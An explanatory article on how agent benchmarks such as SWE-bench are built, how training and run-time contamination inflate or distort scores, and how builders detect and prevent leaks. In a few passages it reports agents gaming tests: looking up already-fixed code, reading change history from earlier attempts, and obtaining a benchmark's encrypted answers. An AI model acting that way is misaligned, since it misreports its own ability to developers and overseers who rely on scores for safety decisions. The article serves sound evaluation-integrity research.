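# Keeping agent benchmarks trustworthy: leaked answers, realistic environments, repeatable runs and difficulty levels

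## What does an agent benchmark consist of, and how can its score mislead?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for an AI agent to do on a computer, and a way to check whether it did them. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a terminal, a browser, or a mouse and keyboard. One task might be to fix a bug in a program, another to change a flight booking. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that pass the check. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress.

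Earlier tests of language models mostly posed questions. A multiple-choice test, for example, can be graded by counting the answers that match an answer key. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why agent benchmarks are harder to get right. The benchmark's builders must supply a working environment and tools as well as a question, and the agent produces something unstructured, such as a set of edited files, that can't be graded by simply checking it against a key.

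### From bug report to test task

The best-known source of such jobs is GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. A repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Users report bugs or ask for features by opening an issue. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. A merged pull request that resolves an issue therefore pairs a problem from real use with a solution the maintainers accepted. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such pairs into a benchmark.

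One SWE-bench task came from a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue showed that the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because its code used a variable before assigning it a value. The pull request that fixed the bug added a test that checks whether kernS turns this input into the right expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a good task because the issue clearly describes the problem and the test checks for exactly that problem.

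To turn a pull request into a task, Jimenez and colleagues find the base commit, which is the state of the repository just before the fix. They keep their own copy of the repository's history so that this state stays available whatever the owners do later. The developer's changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path become the test patch. The rest become the gold patch, which serves as the reference solution. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the gold patch just adds two lines that prevent a needless database query. The agent's instruction is the text of the issue, without any comments written after the developer started committing the fix, since those could reveal the solution.

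Next, a script adds the new tests to the old code and records which tests pass before and after it applies the gold patch. Tests that go from fail to pass show whether a fix resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times are regression tests, which show whether a fix has broken something that used to work. Jimenez and colleagues throw out a candidate if the software does not install or if no test goes from fail to pass. They also try to throw out candidates whose tests call a function that only the gold patch creates, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. Of about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects, 2,294 became tasks.

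In the median task, the issue is 140 words long and the repository holds almost 1,900 files. The gold patch changes about 15 lines. One test has to go from fail to pass, and 51 have to keep passing.

The agent receives the issue and the repository in its old state, but never sees the tests or the gold patch. When it finishes, a script resets the repository to the base commit, adds the test patch, applies the agent's changes and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, whether or not the agent's code resembles the gold patch.

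The first models tested on SWE-bench did not work as agents. They received a selection of files and wrote a patch in one go, and the best of them, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness. Model announcements came to include it routinely, and the top score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons.

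### The parts of an agent task

Benchmarks outside programming have the same parts under other names. Each item in a benchmark is a task, which consists of an instruction, an environment and a grader.

The environment consists of the files, software, network access and computing resources available to the agent. For programming tasks it is usually a container, an isolated package of software and files that starts in the same state each time. Desktop tasks tend to need a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer whose state the testers can save and restore.

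The grader, which decides whether the task was done, may be a set of tests, a script, a person or another language model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome the grader should check is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The harness, often called a scaffold, is the program that passes the model its task, runs its tool calls and sets its limits. It can greatly affect the score. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) conclude that scores on that benchmark reflect the harness as much as the model. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together. The harness also keeps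 the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run, which investigators can read to find out how the agent came to pass or fail.

The environment an agent runs in can affect its score, which is not true of a question-and-answer test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a command-line terminal. One task is to fit a statistical model to data. Some AI models start by installing large Python packages, which works if the container has plenty of memory. If memory is tight, the container runs out during installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Which approach succeeds therefore depends on the memory limit, which the tester may have set without much thought.

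### Contamination and validity

An agent can pass a task because it already has the answer. This can happen through training contamination, which is the presence of benchmark problems or solutions in a model's training data. For instance, a model trained on a recent copy of SymPy was trained on the corrected version of kernS. OpenAI compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. Those students will do better than students who never saw them, even if they don't memorise the answers. Benchmark builders have two common defences. One is the canary string, a unique random string placed in the benchmark's files. Developers can use it to filter those files out of training data, and others can use it to check whether they did. The other is a held-out set of test tasks that the builders keep private.

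Run-time contamination, which Hamin and Edelman call "solution contamination", happens when an agent finds answers during the test that the testers meant to keep from it. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which they wrote at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of the US standards agency NIST), describes agents that were supposed to fix a bug but instead looked up a newer version of the code in which the bug was already fixed. The two kinds of contamination need different remedies. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from downloading the newer code, but it doesn't help if the model has already memorized that code.

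The task or the grader can also be faulty. Zhu and colleagues, who wrote a checklist for benchmark builders, distinguish two properties a sound benchmark needs.

*Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse because an airline's rules forbid them, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returns nothing also passes these tasks, even though it never checked the rules.

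*Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a result if and only if the agent did the task. A SWE-bench patch can pass every test and still leave the bug in place for inputs that the tests do not cover. In principle, this could happen even with the well-made SymPy task, because its new test checks one expression, and a patch that handled only that expression would pass it.

The two kinds of failure can overlap. In another SWE-bench task, the reported issue is that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores one of the options a user can set. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see. This can be seen as a failure of outcome validity, because the grader rejects reasonable fixes, or of task validity, because programming skill alone cannot solve the task as written. OpenAI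 considers the task nearly impossible.

### Faults that raise, lower or scatter a score

Each "if and only if" can fail in two directions, with different effects on the score. If an agent can pass without having the ability, or without doing the job, the score will be too high. Both kinds of contamination have this effect, and so do incomplete tests. Leftovers from earlier attempts can also raise the score. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the change history left by previous attempts.

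A benchmark score is too low when a capable agent fails because of a flaw in the benchmark. The scikit-learn task is one example. Others are a task that doesn't say where to put a file even though the tests check only one location, and a grader that rejects 96.12 because the reference answer is 96.124991. A badly configured environment can also make tests fail regardless of what the agent has written.

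A benchmark can both reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones, and these faults can hide each other. Suppose that in a set of 100 tasks, 10 reject every correct solution and another 10 pass every agent. An agent able to do half of such tasks will solve 40 of the 80 sound ones and pass the 10 that accept anything, so it scores 50, the same as on a perfect benchmark. An agent able to do 90% will score 82, and one able to do 10% will score 18. The average looks reasonable, but the gap between strong and weak agents shrinks by a fifth. Training contamination can also distort scores, because a model that has memorized the gold patch knows the requirements that the issue left out. It can therefore pass tasks that an equally skilled agent that hasn't memorized the patch has to fail.

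Other faults make the same agent score differently from one run to the next. Language models choose their words partly at random, and one early choice can change the course of a long task. Testers therefore often run each task several times and report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at one task, 50% at a second and never at a third, its pass@1 is about 47%. A single run through the three tasks can't produce that score, because it will give 67% a little under half the time, 33% half the time and occasionally zero.

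Repeating runs averages out this kind of chance, but it does not remove differences between laboratories' set-ups, such as memory, time limits or the speed of the connection to the model. Anthropic's engineers noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model slows down under heavy traffic, though they did not measure the effect.

Scatter is most misleading when a benchmark nears saturation, the point at which the strongest models solve nearly all tasks and the score no longer separates them. Only the hardest tasks remain, so a large gain in ability may add just a point or two. Differences in set-up can easily change the score by that much.

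### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmark results to decide whether a model is safe to release. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests to rate how far a model could act on its own under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks from its models. A score that is too low is more dangerous here than one that is too high, because a company could release a model without the precautions its real abilities call for. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* adds that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and steer research towards the wrong problems.

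Unfairly low benchmark scores can mislead buyers, as inflated ones can. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that accompanied draft guidance in January 2026, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. How much weight they give to benchmarks is less certain. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, industry and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against them. They found that a low score could rule a model out, but a high score did not guarantee deployment, and people who worked on products or policy often wanted further tests of their own. The sample is small, and the interviews date from September 2024, when agents were much less common at work. If buyers still behave this way, their own trials will catch some models with inflated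 scores, but a good model with an unfairly low score may never get a trial.

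## How can anyone tell that a model was trained on the test?

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included a benchmark. They have to infer this from public information about the benchmark and from how the model behaves. Some methods prove only that the answers were available for the model to learn. Others show that the model memorized them, but not whether memorization changed its score.

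### How tasks get into training data

Test answers leak into training data mainly through the code itself. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that people who build training sets for code models tend to take a recent snapshot of each repository, so that the model learns current versions of libraries. Such a snapshot contains the gold patches as ordinary source code, with nothing to mark them as test answers. Other people's copies of a repository add further versions, including fixes that the original project has since rewritten.

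Release notes also give the names of new functions and options, which can be all an agent needs if the hidden tests expect a particular name. SWE-bench itself is public, so a model may have trained on the task texts alongside their solutions. People also write about the benchmark, and its leaderboard publishes logs of submitted runs. The log of a successful run contains a working fix. That fix may look nothing like the gold patch, so a filter that searches training data for gold patches could miss it.

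### Searching the training data

When a training set is public, anyone can search it for the benchmark. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) treats a text match as direct evidence of contamination and proposes reporting the percentage of the benchmark that appears in the training set. Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2, a public collection of code that runs to September 2023, and found all 12 repositories behind SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the gold patches, the benchmark's reference solutions. A model trained on the whole collection was therefore trained on those solutions, but a text match can't show how much of them it retains.

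For models with secret training data, the same researchers built a two-stage substitute. The first stage tests whether the model has seen the repository. They pick snippets that recur in it, cut each one off just before a rare word that the preceding code doesn't give away, and have the model continue. If a model that never saw the repository would still get the right word 10% of the time, its chance of 7 or more hits in 20 attempts would be about 0.2%. Seven hits would therefore be good evidence that the model had seen the repository. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true of snippets from one project.

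The second stage is done without the model. Wu and colleagues check whether the fix was still in the repository's last version before the model's training cutoff. If the code has changed too much to compare, they run the task's tests on that version.

They validated the method on three open models, where its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was above 0.9. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen contaminated item a higher score than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On closed models, however, the first stage found every repository in every model. The verdict on any one task then depended only on the history of the code and the model's cutoff date, which they had to estimate if the developer had not published it. A verdict of contamination therefore means that the fix was probably in the model's training data, whether or not the model learned anything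 from it.

### Asking the model for the answer

A canary string allows a cleaner test, provided the tester can see the probabilities the model assigns to text. The tester compares the canary's probability with those of, say, 999 fresh random strings in the same format. If the model was not trained on the canary, the canary has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. A model that writes out the whole string on request leaves even less doubt, since 32 random hexadecimal digits can take about 3 × 10³⁸ values. Either result is strong evidence that the training data contained the string, though possibly only in a web page that quotes it. A negative result proves little, because someone may have copied the tasks without the string, and the gold patches in Django's own repository never carried one.

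Testers can also try to get the solution itself out of the model. OpenAI did this on a large scale after GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible as written. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new option called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 described an option of that name as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", noted that the code it was given might be older, and decided to add it. Django did introduce the option in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had knowledge of the release notes. Memory very likely changed the result here, because a programmer with only the issue and the old code would have had little reason to choose that name.

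To gauge the extent of the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. It could change the tested model's general instructions, reword its questions, or write the opening words of the reply for the model to continue. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new task-specific information had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then manually reviewed the examples they published.

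All three models reproduced some gold patches or details of the task text. The published examples are not equally convincing, though.

GPT-5.2 received the ID and part of the title of the Django task about a needless database query. It reproduced the condition from the gold patch exactly, including a check for a missing password that the title doesn't mention. But it put the two lines too early in the function, where they would block logins on some sites that identify users by email address. A good programmer could have guessed much of this from the title.

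Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and the code below it word for word. The gold patch (the reference fix) deletes those lines, so they were already in the repository that every agent is given. The question had also described the change, so the answer is better evidence that Claude trained on Astropy's old code than that it knew the fix.

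Given only a task ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the subject of the issue, the old and new patterns for checking usernames, and the line number of the change. That is very hard to explain unless the model had memorized them. But the ID contains the pull request number, so the model may have learned the connection from GitHub rather than from a copy of the benchmark.

OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It also ran the procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, and found contamination that was much rarer and milder, with no model producing a complete gold patch word for word.

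*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how widespread leakage is. Human testers revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, from general to specific, without giving it access to the code, and watched for correct details they had not yet shown. For every model, they found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recall of actual patch or test content in more than 18%. The higher figure seems to include cases where the model only named the right file or function. Without the same probe on tasks too new to have been in training, it is hard to know how often the testers mistook a skilled guess for memory.

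The issue text can also contain the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches that an agent running on GPT-4 wrote for SWE-bench. In about a third of cases, the issue included the complete solution. A model that repeats such a patch may have copied it from the issue rather than learned it in training.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) showed models only the code that comes before each edit, without the issue. Claude 4 Opus wrote at least one edited passage exactly as it appears in the gold patch in 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these passages are only one line long, which a model may get right from the context alone.

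### Jobs that seem to need memory

Liang and colleagues also gave models two tasks without the information that an honest solution would seem to need. In one, a model sees the repository's name and the issue's text, and has to give the path of a file that the gold patch changes. It gets no list of files, and the repositories average more than 700 Python files. In the other, the researchers delete the functions that the gold patch changes, and the model has to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also occur in the real one (a token is a word or part of a word).

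The table gives their results for the model that did best on SWE-bench Verified in each test.

| Source of the tasks | o3 names a correct file | The same, leaving out issues that mention a path | Claude 4 Opus: overlap with the real function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
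| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

The figures fall from top to bottom, as they would if the benchmark's own tasks had appeared most often in the models' training data. All ten models in the file-naming test did worse on the newer issues than on SWE-bench Verified.

But o3 also found the right file for more than half of the issues from other projects, so guessing may explain much of its success. Developers name files after what the code does, so a report that login fails points to a file called something like auth/login.py. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the names help. They trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, to rank 100 candidate files for each issue. A version given only the paths put a correct file first 55.7% of the time, and one also given the first 50 lines of each file did so 57.0% of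 the time. When meaningless codes replaced the paths, the figures fell to 0.3% and 39.7%.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because o3 had no list to choose from and Qwen2.5 may itself have trained on these repositories. Still, a high file-naming score alone is weak evidence of memorization. The drop in scores from older to newer issues in the same projects is stronger evidence.

### Newer tasks and disguised repositories

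A model can't have memorized a fix that someone wrote after its training data were collected. If it does worse on these newer tasks than on older ones from the same projects, it may have memorized some of the older fixes. But the newer issues may also be harder, or developers may have moved files since the model was trained. SWE-bench Verified also has an advantage in these comparisons because developers screened its tasks for clear descriptions. This could account for part of the drop between the first two rows of the table.

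Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by keeping the tasks and disguising the repositories. A translator between the agent and the code renamed files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. When the agent issued a command, the translator restored the real names before running it. The researchers also reworded the issues, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did.

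With all of these changes together, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved fell by 6.0 percentage points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop. Rewording the issue did not change either GPT model's score and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points.

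A disguise might make any repository harder to work in, familiar or not. To check this, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. But on SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter. A similar drop here would be fewer than five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

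Some of the advantage that the disguise removes may be legitimate. An agent that knows where Django keeps its database code will find bugs there faster, as an experienced Django developer would. For the two models whose steps the researchers categorized, more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions without the disguise and 217 with it, and arrived at the same patch. The experiment measures the value of familiarity with a project, and memorized answers are only part of that familiarity.

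### Statistical tests

Membership inference tests look for traces of training in the probabilities a model assigns to a text. The simplest tests assume that a model assigns a higher probability to text from its training data than to new text. But repetitive code gets a high probability even if it wasn't in the training data. Detection is also difficult because large models usually go through their enormous training sets just once, which leaves only a faint trace of any single text, as Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*.

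Gold patches are especially hard to detect in this way. The fix for one Astropy task only changes a 1 to the word "right". Wu and colleagues found that standard detection tests gave the code almost the same score before and after the fix. Across SWE-bench Verified, four such tests did little better than guessing.

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition to find a better method. Competitors had to tell code files that a model had trained on from files that it had not. They could examine the model's internal workings, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. The organizers first removed files that a simple word-counting program could sort correctly, so that entrants could not succeed by spotting differences in vocabulary. Two teams entered. The winner, SERSEM, used the model's internal activations and gave less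 weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and other traces of a human author. It reached an AUC of 0.773 on one model and 0.753 on another that the teams could not practise on. The other entry and the organizers' three baseline methods all stayed below 0.62. Given one file from the training data and one from outside it, even the winner would rank them in the wrong order about one time in four, which is too unreliable for a verdict on a single task.

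Pooling evidence from a whole dataset works better. CoDeC, a method from Zawalski and colleagues, measures how well a model predicts an item from a dataset, then measures again with another item from the same dataset placed before the first. The extra item usually helps if the dataset is unfamiliar, because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little and can interfere with what the model has memorized. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items on which the model becomes less confident. In tests on models with known training data, it separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%.

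The inventors warn that a high score does not prove that the dataset was in training, because closely related data can have the same effect. When they trained a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it also scored high on MMLU questions that were not in its training data. This matters for benchmark audits because many benchmarks have a public part meant for training and a separate test part, and a developer who trained only on the public part could get a high score without having done anything wrong.

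*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other dataset-level methods in this way. Across 25 models, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct, counting "uncertain" as a failure, and each method failed for a different reason.

CoDeC could not distinguish the two parts of a dataset. On four text collections, it always classified both parts as text the models had trained on, so it was right half the time.

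LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect data with similar data that the model is known not to have seen. It was correct in 28 of 32 cases on the same collections, where the two sets of data were closely alike. But it wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2, a model with published training data, had trained on the training part of MMLU. This is probably because MMLU's training and test questions differ in style or difficulty, and the method treated that difference as a sign of exposure.

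Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids the need for unseen data by having a small model write imitations. When that model had 2,000 documents to learn from, its imitations were so poor that a classifier could pick them out from the text alone. In that trial, 12 of 32 verdicts were correct, fewer than the 16 that always answering "not trained" would get. When a generator trained on far more text wrote the imitations, 23 verdicts were correct. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so it offers less material than the 2,000-document trial did.

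These results are consistent with the near-perfect AUC in the CoDeC paper, because telling different datasets apart is much easier than telling two halves of one dataset apart. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) supports this with a newer detector that needs only the text a model writes. At a setting meant to keep false alarms to about 5%, it correctly flagged 116 of 129 datasets the models had trained on and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 they had not. CoDeC correctly flagged 110 at a similar false-alarm rate. Detectors this accurate can give good reason to suspect that a model trained on a benchmark as a whole.

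A clean result is less reassuring, because later training can hide the signs of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that had trained on benchmark answers and was then trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. After 110 steps, one detector's average AUC had dropped from about 87% to 58%. Developers commonly train agents with reinforcement learning, so a contaminated agent may well go undetected.

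### From exposure to inflation

Even proof that a model saw the answers doesn't show how much they raised its score. Suppose a model has seen the answers to 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and solves 80 of those 100. It might have solved all 80 without the answers, or none of them, so its score could be too high by anything from 0 to 16 percentage points. Measuring the difference directly would require training the same model again without those answers, which is rarely affordable and which outsiders can't do at all.

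Seeing a fix in training does not guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues examined 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the ten leading submissions all failed, although the fixes had probably been in the models' training data. The most common reason, in 16 cases, was that the agent looked for the bug in the wrong place.

The same researchers estimated inflation by dropping every task that their method flagged and recalculating the scores. The top submission fell from 78.8% on all 500 tasks to 74.7% on the 174 that remained, but those 174 include a smaller share of easy tasks. Reweighting the published results by difficulty level to match the original mix gives a score of about 77.6%, which reduces the gap from 4.1 points to 1.2. For GPT-4, a much older model, the gap is still large after the same correction, with 22.4% on all tasks and about 15% on the clean ones. The flagged tasks may still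 have been easier in ways that the difficulty levels don't capture.

Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, where the success rates of the top ten submissions fell by at least a fifth. But at most 25 such tasks remain after filtering. Several agents went from 14 successes in 42 tasks to 6 in 25, and two more successes would have removed nearly all of the drop.

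OpenAI's 31 almost impossible tasks give another rough estimate of how much memory raised GPT-5.2's score. If the model solved all 31 from memory, they would account for 6.2 points. However, OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of them, and memory may also have helped on tasks that could be solved without it.

A drop in a model's score from one benchmark to a newer one measures contamination only if the two are equally hard and their tests equally fair. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the 110 tasks created after the model's release, a gap of nearly 30 points, but the newer tasks were also harder. When Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, the same model's score fell 11 points, and part of that drop reflected ordinary familiarity with the projects.

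An older model can help separate difficulty from memory if its training ended before either set of tasks existed. If it scores 40% on the first set and 25% on the second, memory can't explain the 15-point gap. If a newer model exposed only to the first set scores 70% and 45%, its gap is 25 points, and memory might explain the extra 10. This assumes that greater skill would have raised both scores by the same amount, which is doubtful when one set is much harder than the other.

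## How can test problems be kept out of training data?

It is hard to prove that a model learned from a test, so benchmark builders try to keep their tasks out of training data. Few of their methods work without help from the developers who collect that data.

### Canary strings

The canary string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. Its creators wanted the task files, and any discussion of the benchmark, to contain one unique hexadecimal string, according to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. A developer can search every document in a web crawl for that string and remove any that contain it. The search takes little compute, and the developer doesn't need to know what the tasks look like. Many later benchmarks use a longer string that contains the BIG-bench one, so a filter for the original also removes tasks from benchmarks the developer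 has never heard of.

A canary string only works if it stays with the tasks. Some builders never add one. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the widely used question sets ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have none. People who copy a task may leave the string out, and a paraphrase on a forum or a transcript of an agent at work will usually lack it. The gold patches in the projects' own repositories never contain it.

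The developer also has to run the filter. The blog post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models trained on data containing the BIG-bench canary string, and adds Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which can both reproduce it. The Claude results are puzzling because Anthropic's public statements suggest that it filters on canaries. The BIG-bench tasks themselves also leaked. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI found the benchmark too compromised to use.

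Some builders also use a canary string to detect leaks of private data. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same string in its public repository and in every task of an unpublished set. If a model reproduces the string although its developer never had access to the repository, the private set has probably leaked. But outsiders rarely know what a developer has crawled, so they would struggle to rule out the public repository as the source. A second string, used only in the private files, would give clearer evidence of a leak.

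### The dispute over Google's filter

Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, confirmed that Google does not filter on canary strings. The blog post calls this a mistake. Google looks for the content of benchmark questions instead, so it can miss any benchmark it didn't think to exclude. The post also warns about pages that discuss a benchmark without being part of it, such as a blog post with a model's reasoning on the problems, or a conversation between ornithologists about a test question on hummingbirds.

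In the comments, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's filter is the stronger of the two. It removes any text that includes a benchmark question, with or without the string, so it should catch both the model's reasoning and what the ornithologists wrote. Google chose the method for that reason. The commenter would still prefer both filters.

Neither side gives a miss rate, so we can't tell from the exchange which filter removes more. But the two filters miss different pages. A content filter catches a question that someone copied without its canary, and a canary filter catches a benchmark that the developer overlooked. Using both has little downside beyond losing some harmless pages about AI testing.

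Rewording test questions can defeat both. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which rephrased test questions got past filters that look for matching word sequences. A fairly small model trained on those questions then scored as well as GPT-4.

### Encrypted files

Jacovi and colleagues recommend that builders encrypt their test data and publish the key next to it. This stops automatic crawlers, which collect whatever text they find and don't follow instructions for unlocking a file. A zip archive needs a password, because some crawlers automatically unpack archives without one. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest a licence that forbids people to distribute altered versions, so that nobody may post a decrypted copy, and they ask dataset websites not to show test data in their online viewers. OpenAI also recommended password protection when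 it gave up SWE-bench Verified.

Encryption of this kind only prevents accidents. Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers want clean tests and won't cheat. Anyone who has the key can train on the tasks or post them in plain text. An agent may also be able to use the key. During a test on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, one agent obtained the encrypted answers.

Encryption also cannot hide an answer that is public somewhere else, so Jacovi and colleagues advise against using material that appears online with its solution. That rule would exclude every task in SWE-bench, because the fixes are public in the projects' own code. Encrypting SWE-bench's files would still hide which tests belong to which issue, but not the fixes themselves.

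Builders can also choose not to publish solutions. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where Hamin and Edelman wrote their study of cheating, suggests giving them out only on request. Some answers can be generated when the test starts. In CVE-Bench, agents attack programs that have known security flaws, and early versions had fixed secrets in their files. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes how the containers now generate these secrets when they start. A model can't have memorized a secret that is newly made for each run, although it may have memorized how to exploit the flaw.

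### Private tasks

The surest way to keep a task off the web is not to publish it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides its 1,865 repository tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Source | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Nothing yet |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories from start-ups | Scores only |

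The held-out set is meant to show later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. That check would be useful now, because OpenAI reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the same models improved much less on the held-out tasks, some of that rise probably came from exposure to the public tasks.

However, the two sets come from different projects, and some projects are much harder than others. Deng and colleagues found repositories where every model solved less than 10% of the tasks and others where some models solved more than half. With only 11 or 12 projects in each set, one set may be harder than the other. The commercial set has the same problem. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of its tasks, compared with 41.8% of the public ones in one run and 25.9% in another run that had tight limits on steps and spending. Deng and colleagues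 attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, but it's impossible to tell from the scores whether memory also contributed.

For a better comparison, *Excess Separability* recommends that builders set aside a random part of the benchmark as private when they create it. Because the split is random, the public and private parts should be about equally hard, apart from random variation, which can be large. If a model solves about 70% of 300 public tasks and there are 100 private ones, a gap of less than 10 percentage points between its two scores could easily be luck. Producing a matching set afterwards is expensive, as the GSM1k team found when it wrote new arithmetic problems to match an older public set.

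Keeping tasks private doesn't hide their solutions if the tasks come from public projects. Some benchmark builders avoid this problem by paying experts to write new tasks. OpenAI did this for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work graded by trained reviewers, and describes the approach as resource-intensive.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how this works for programming. Engineers proposed changes to 87 open-source projects and wrote reference solutions, which they kept unpublished. They could not use bugs that had already been fixed in public, or code that belonged to an employer or client. Thirty-nine engineers took part, but the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them. The team then compared the tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. It published 24 tasks and kept the other 76 private.

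Even these tasks can leak. Some are based on issues that a project has not yet resolved, so its developers may later publish a similar fix. Vrdoljak and colleagues watch the projects for such changes. They also acknowledge that models have probably trained on the projects' existing code. This training can help a model even though the benchmark's solution is hidden.

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways an answer can reach a model, and a held-out set blocks only one, the leak of the test item itself. A model may also have trained on the documents used to make the item, on news of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or on so many similar items that it can follow a pattern without the intended reasoning. An agent can also find the answer during the test.

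CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench that combines some of the public tasks with additional private ones. Secrecy keeps the exact set-up of the private tasks out of training data. But each task in CVE-Bench concerns a known vulnerability, so a model's training data may still describe the flaw, or even ways to exploit it.

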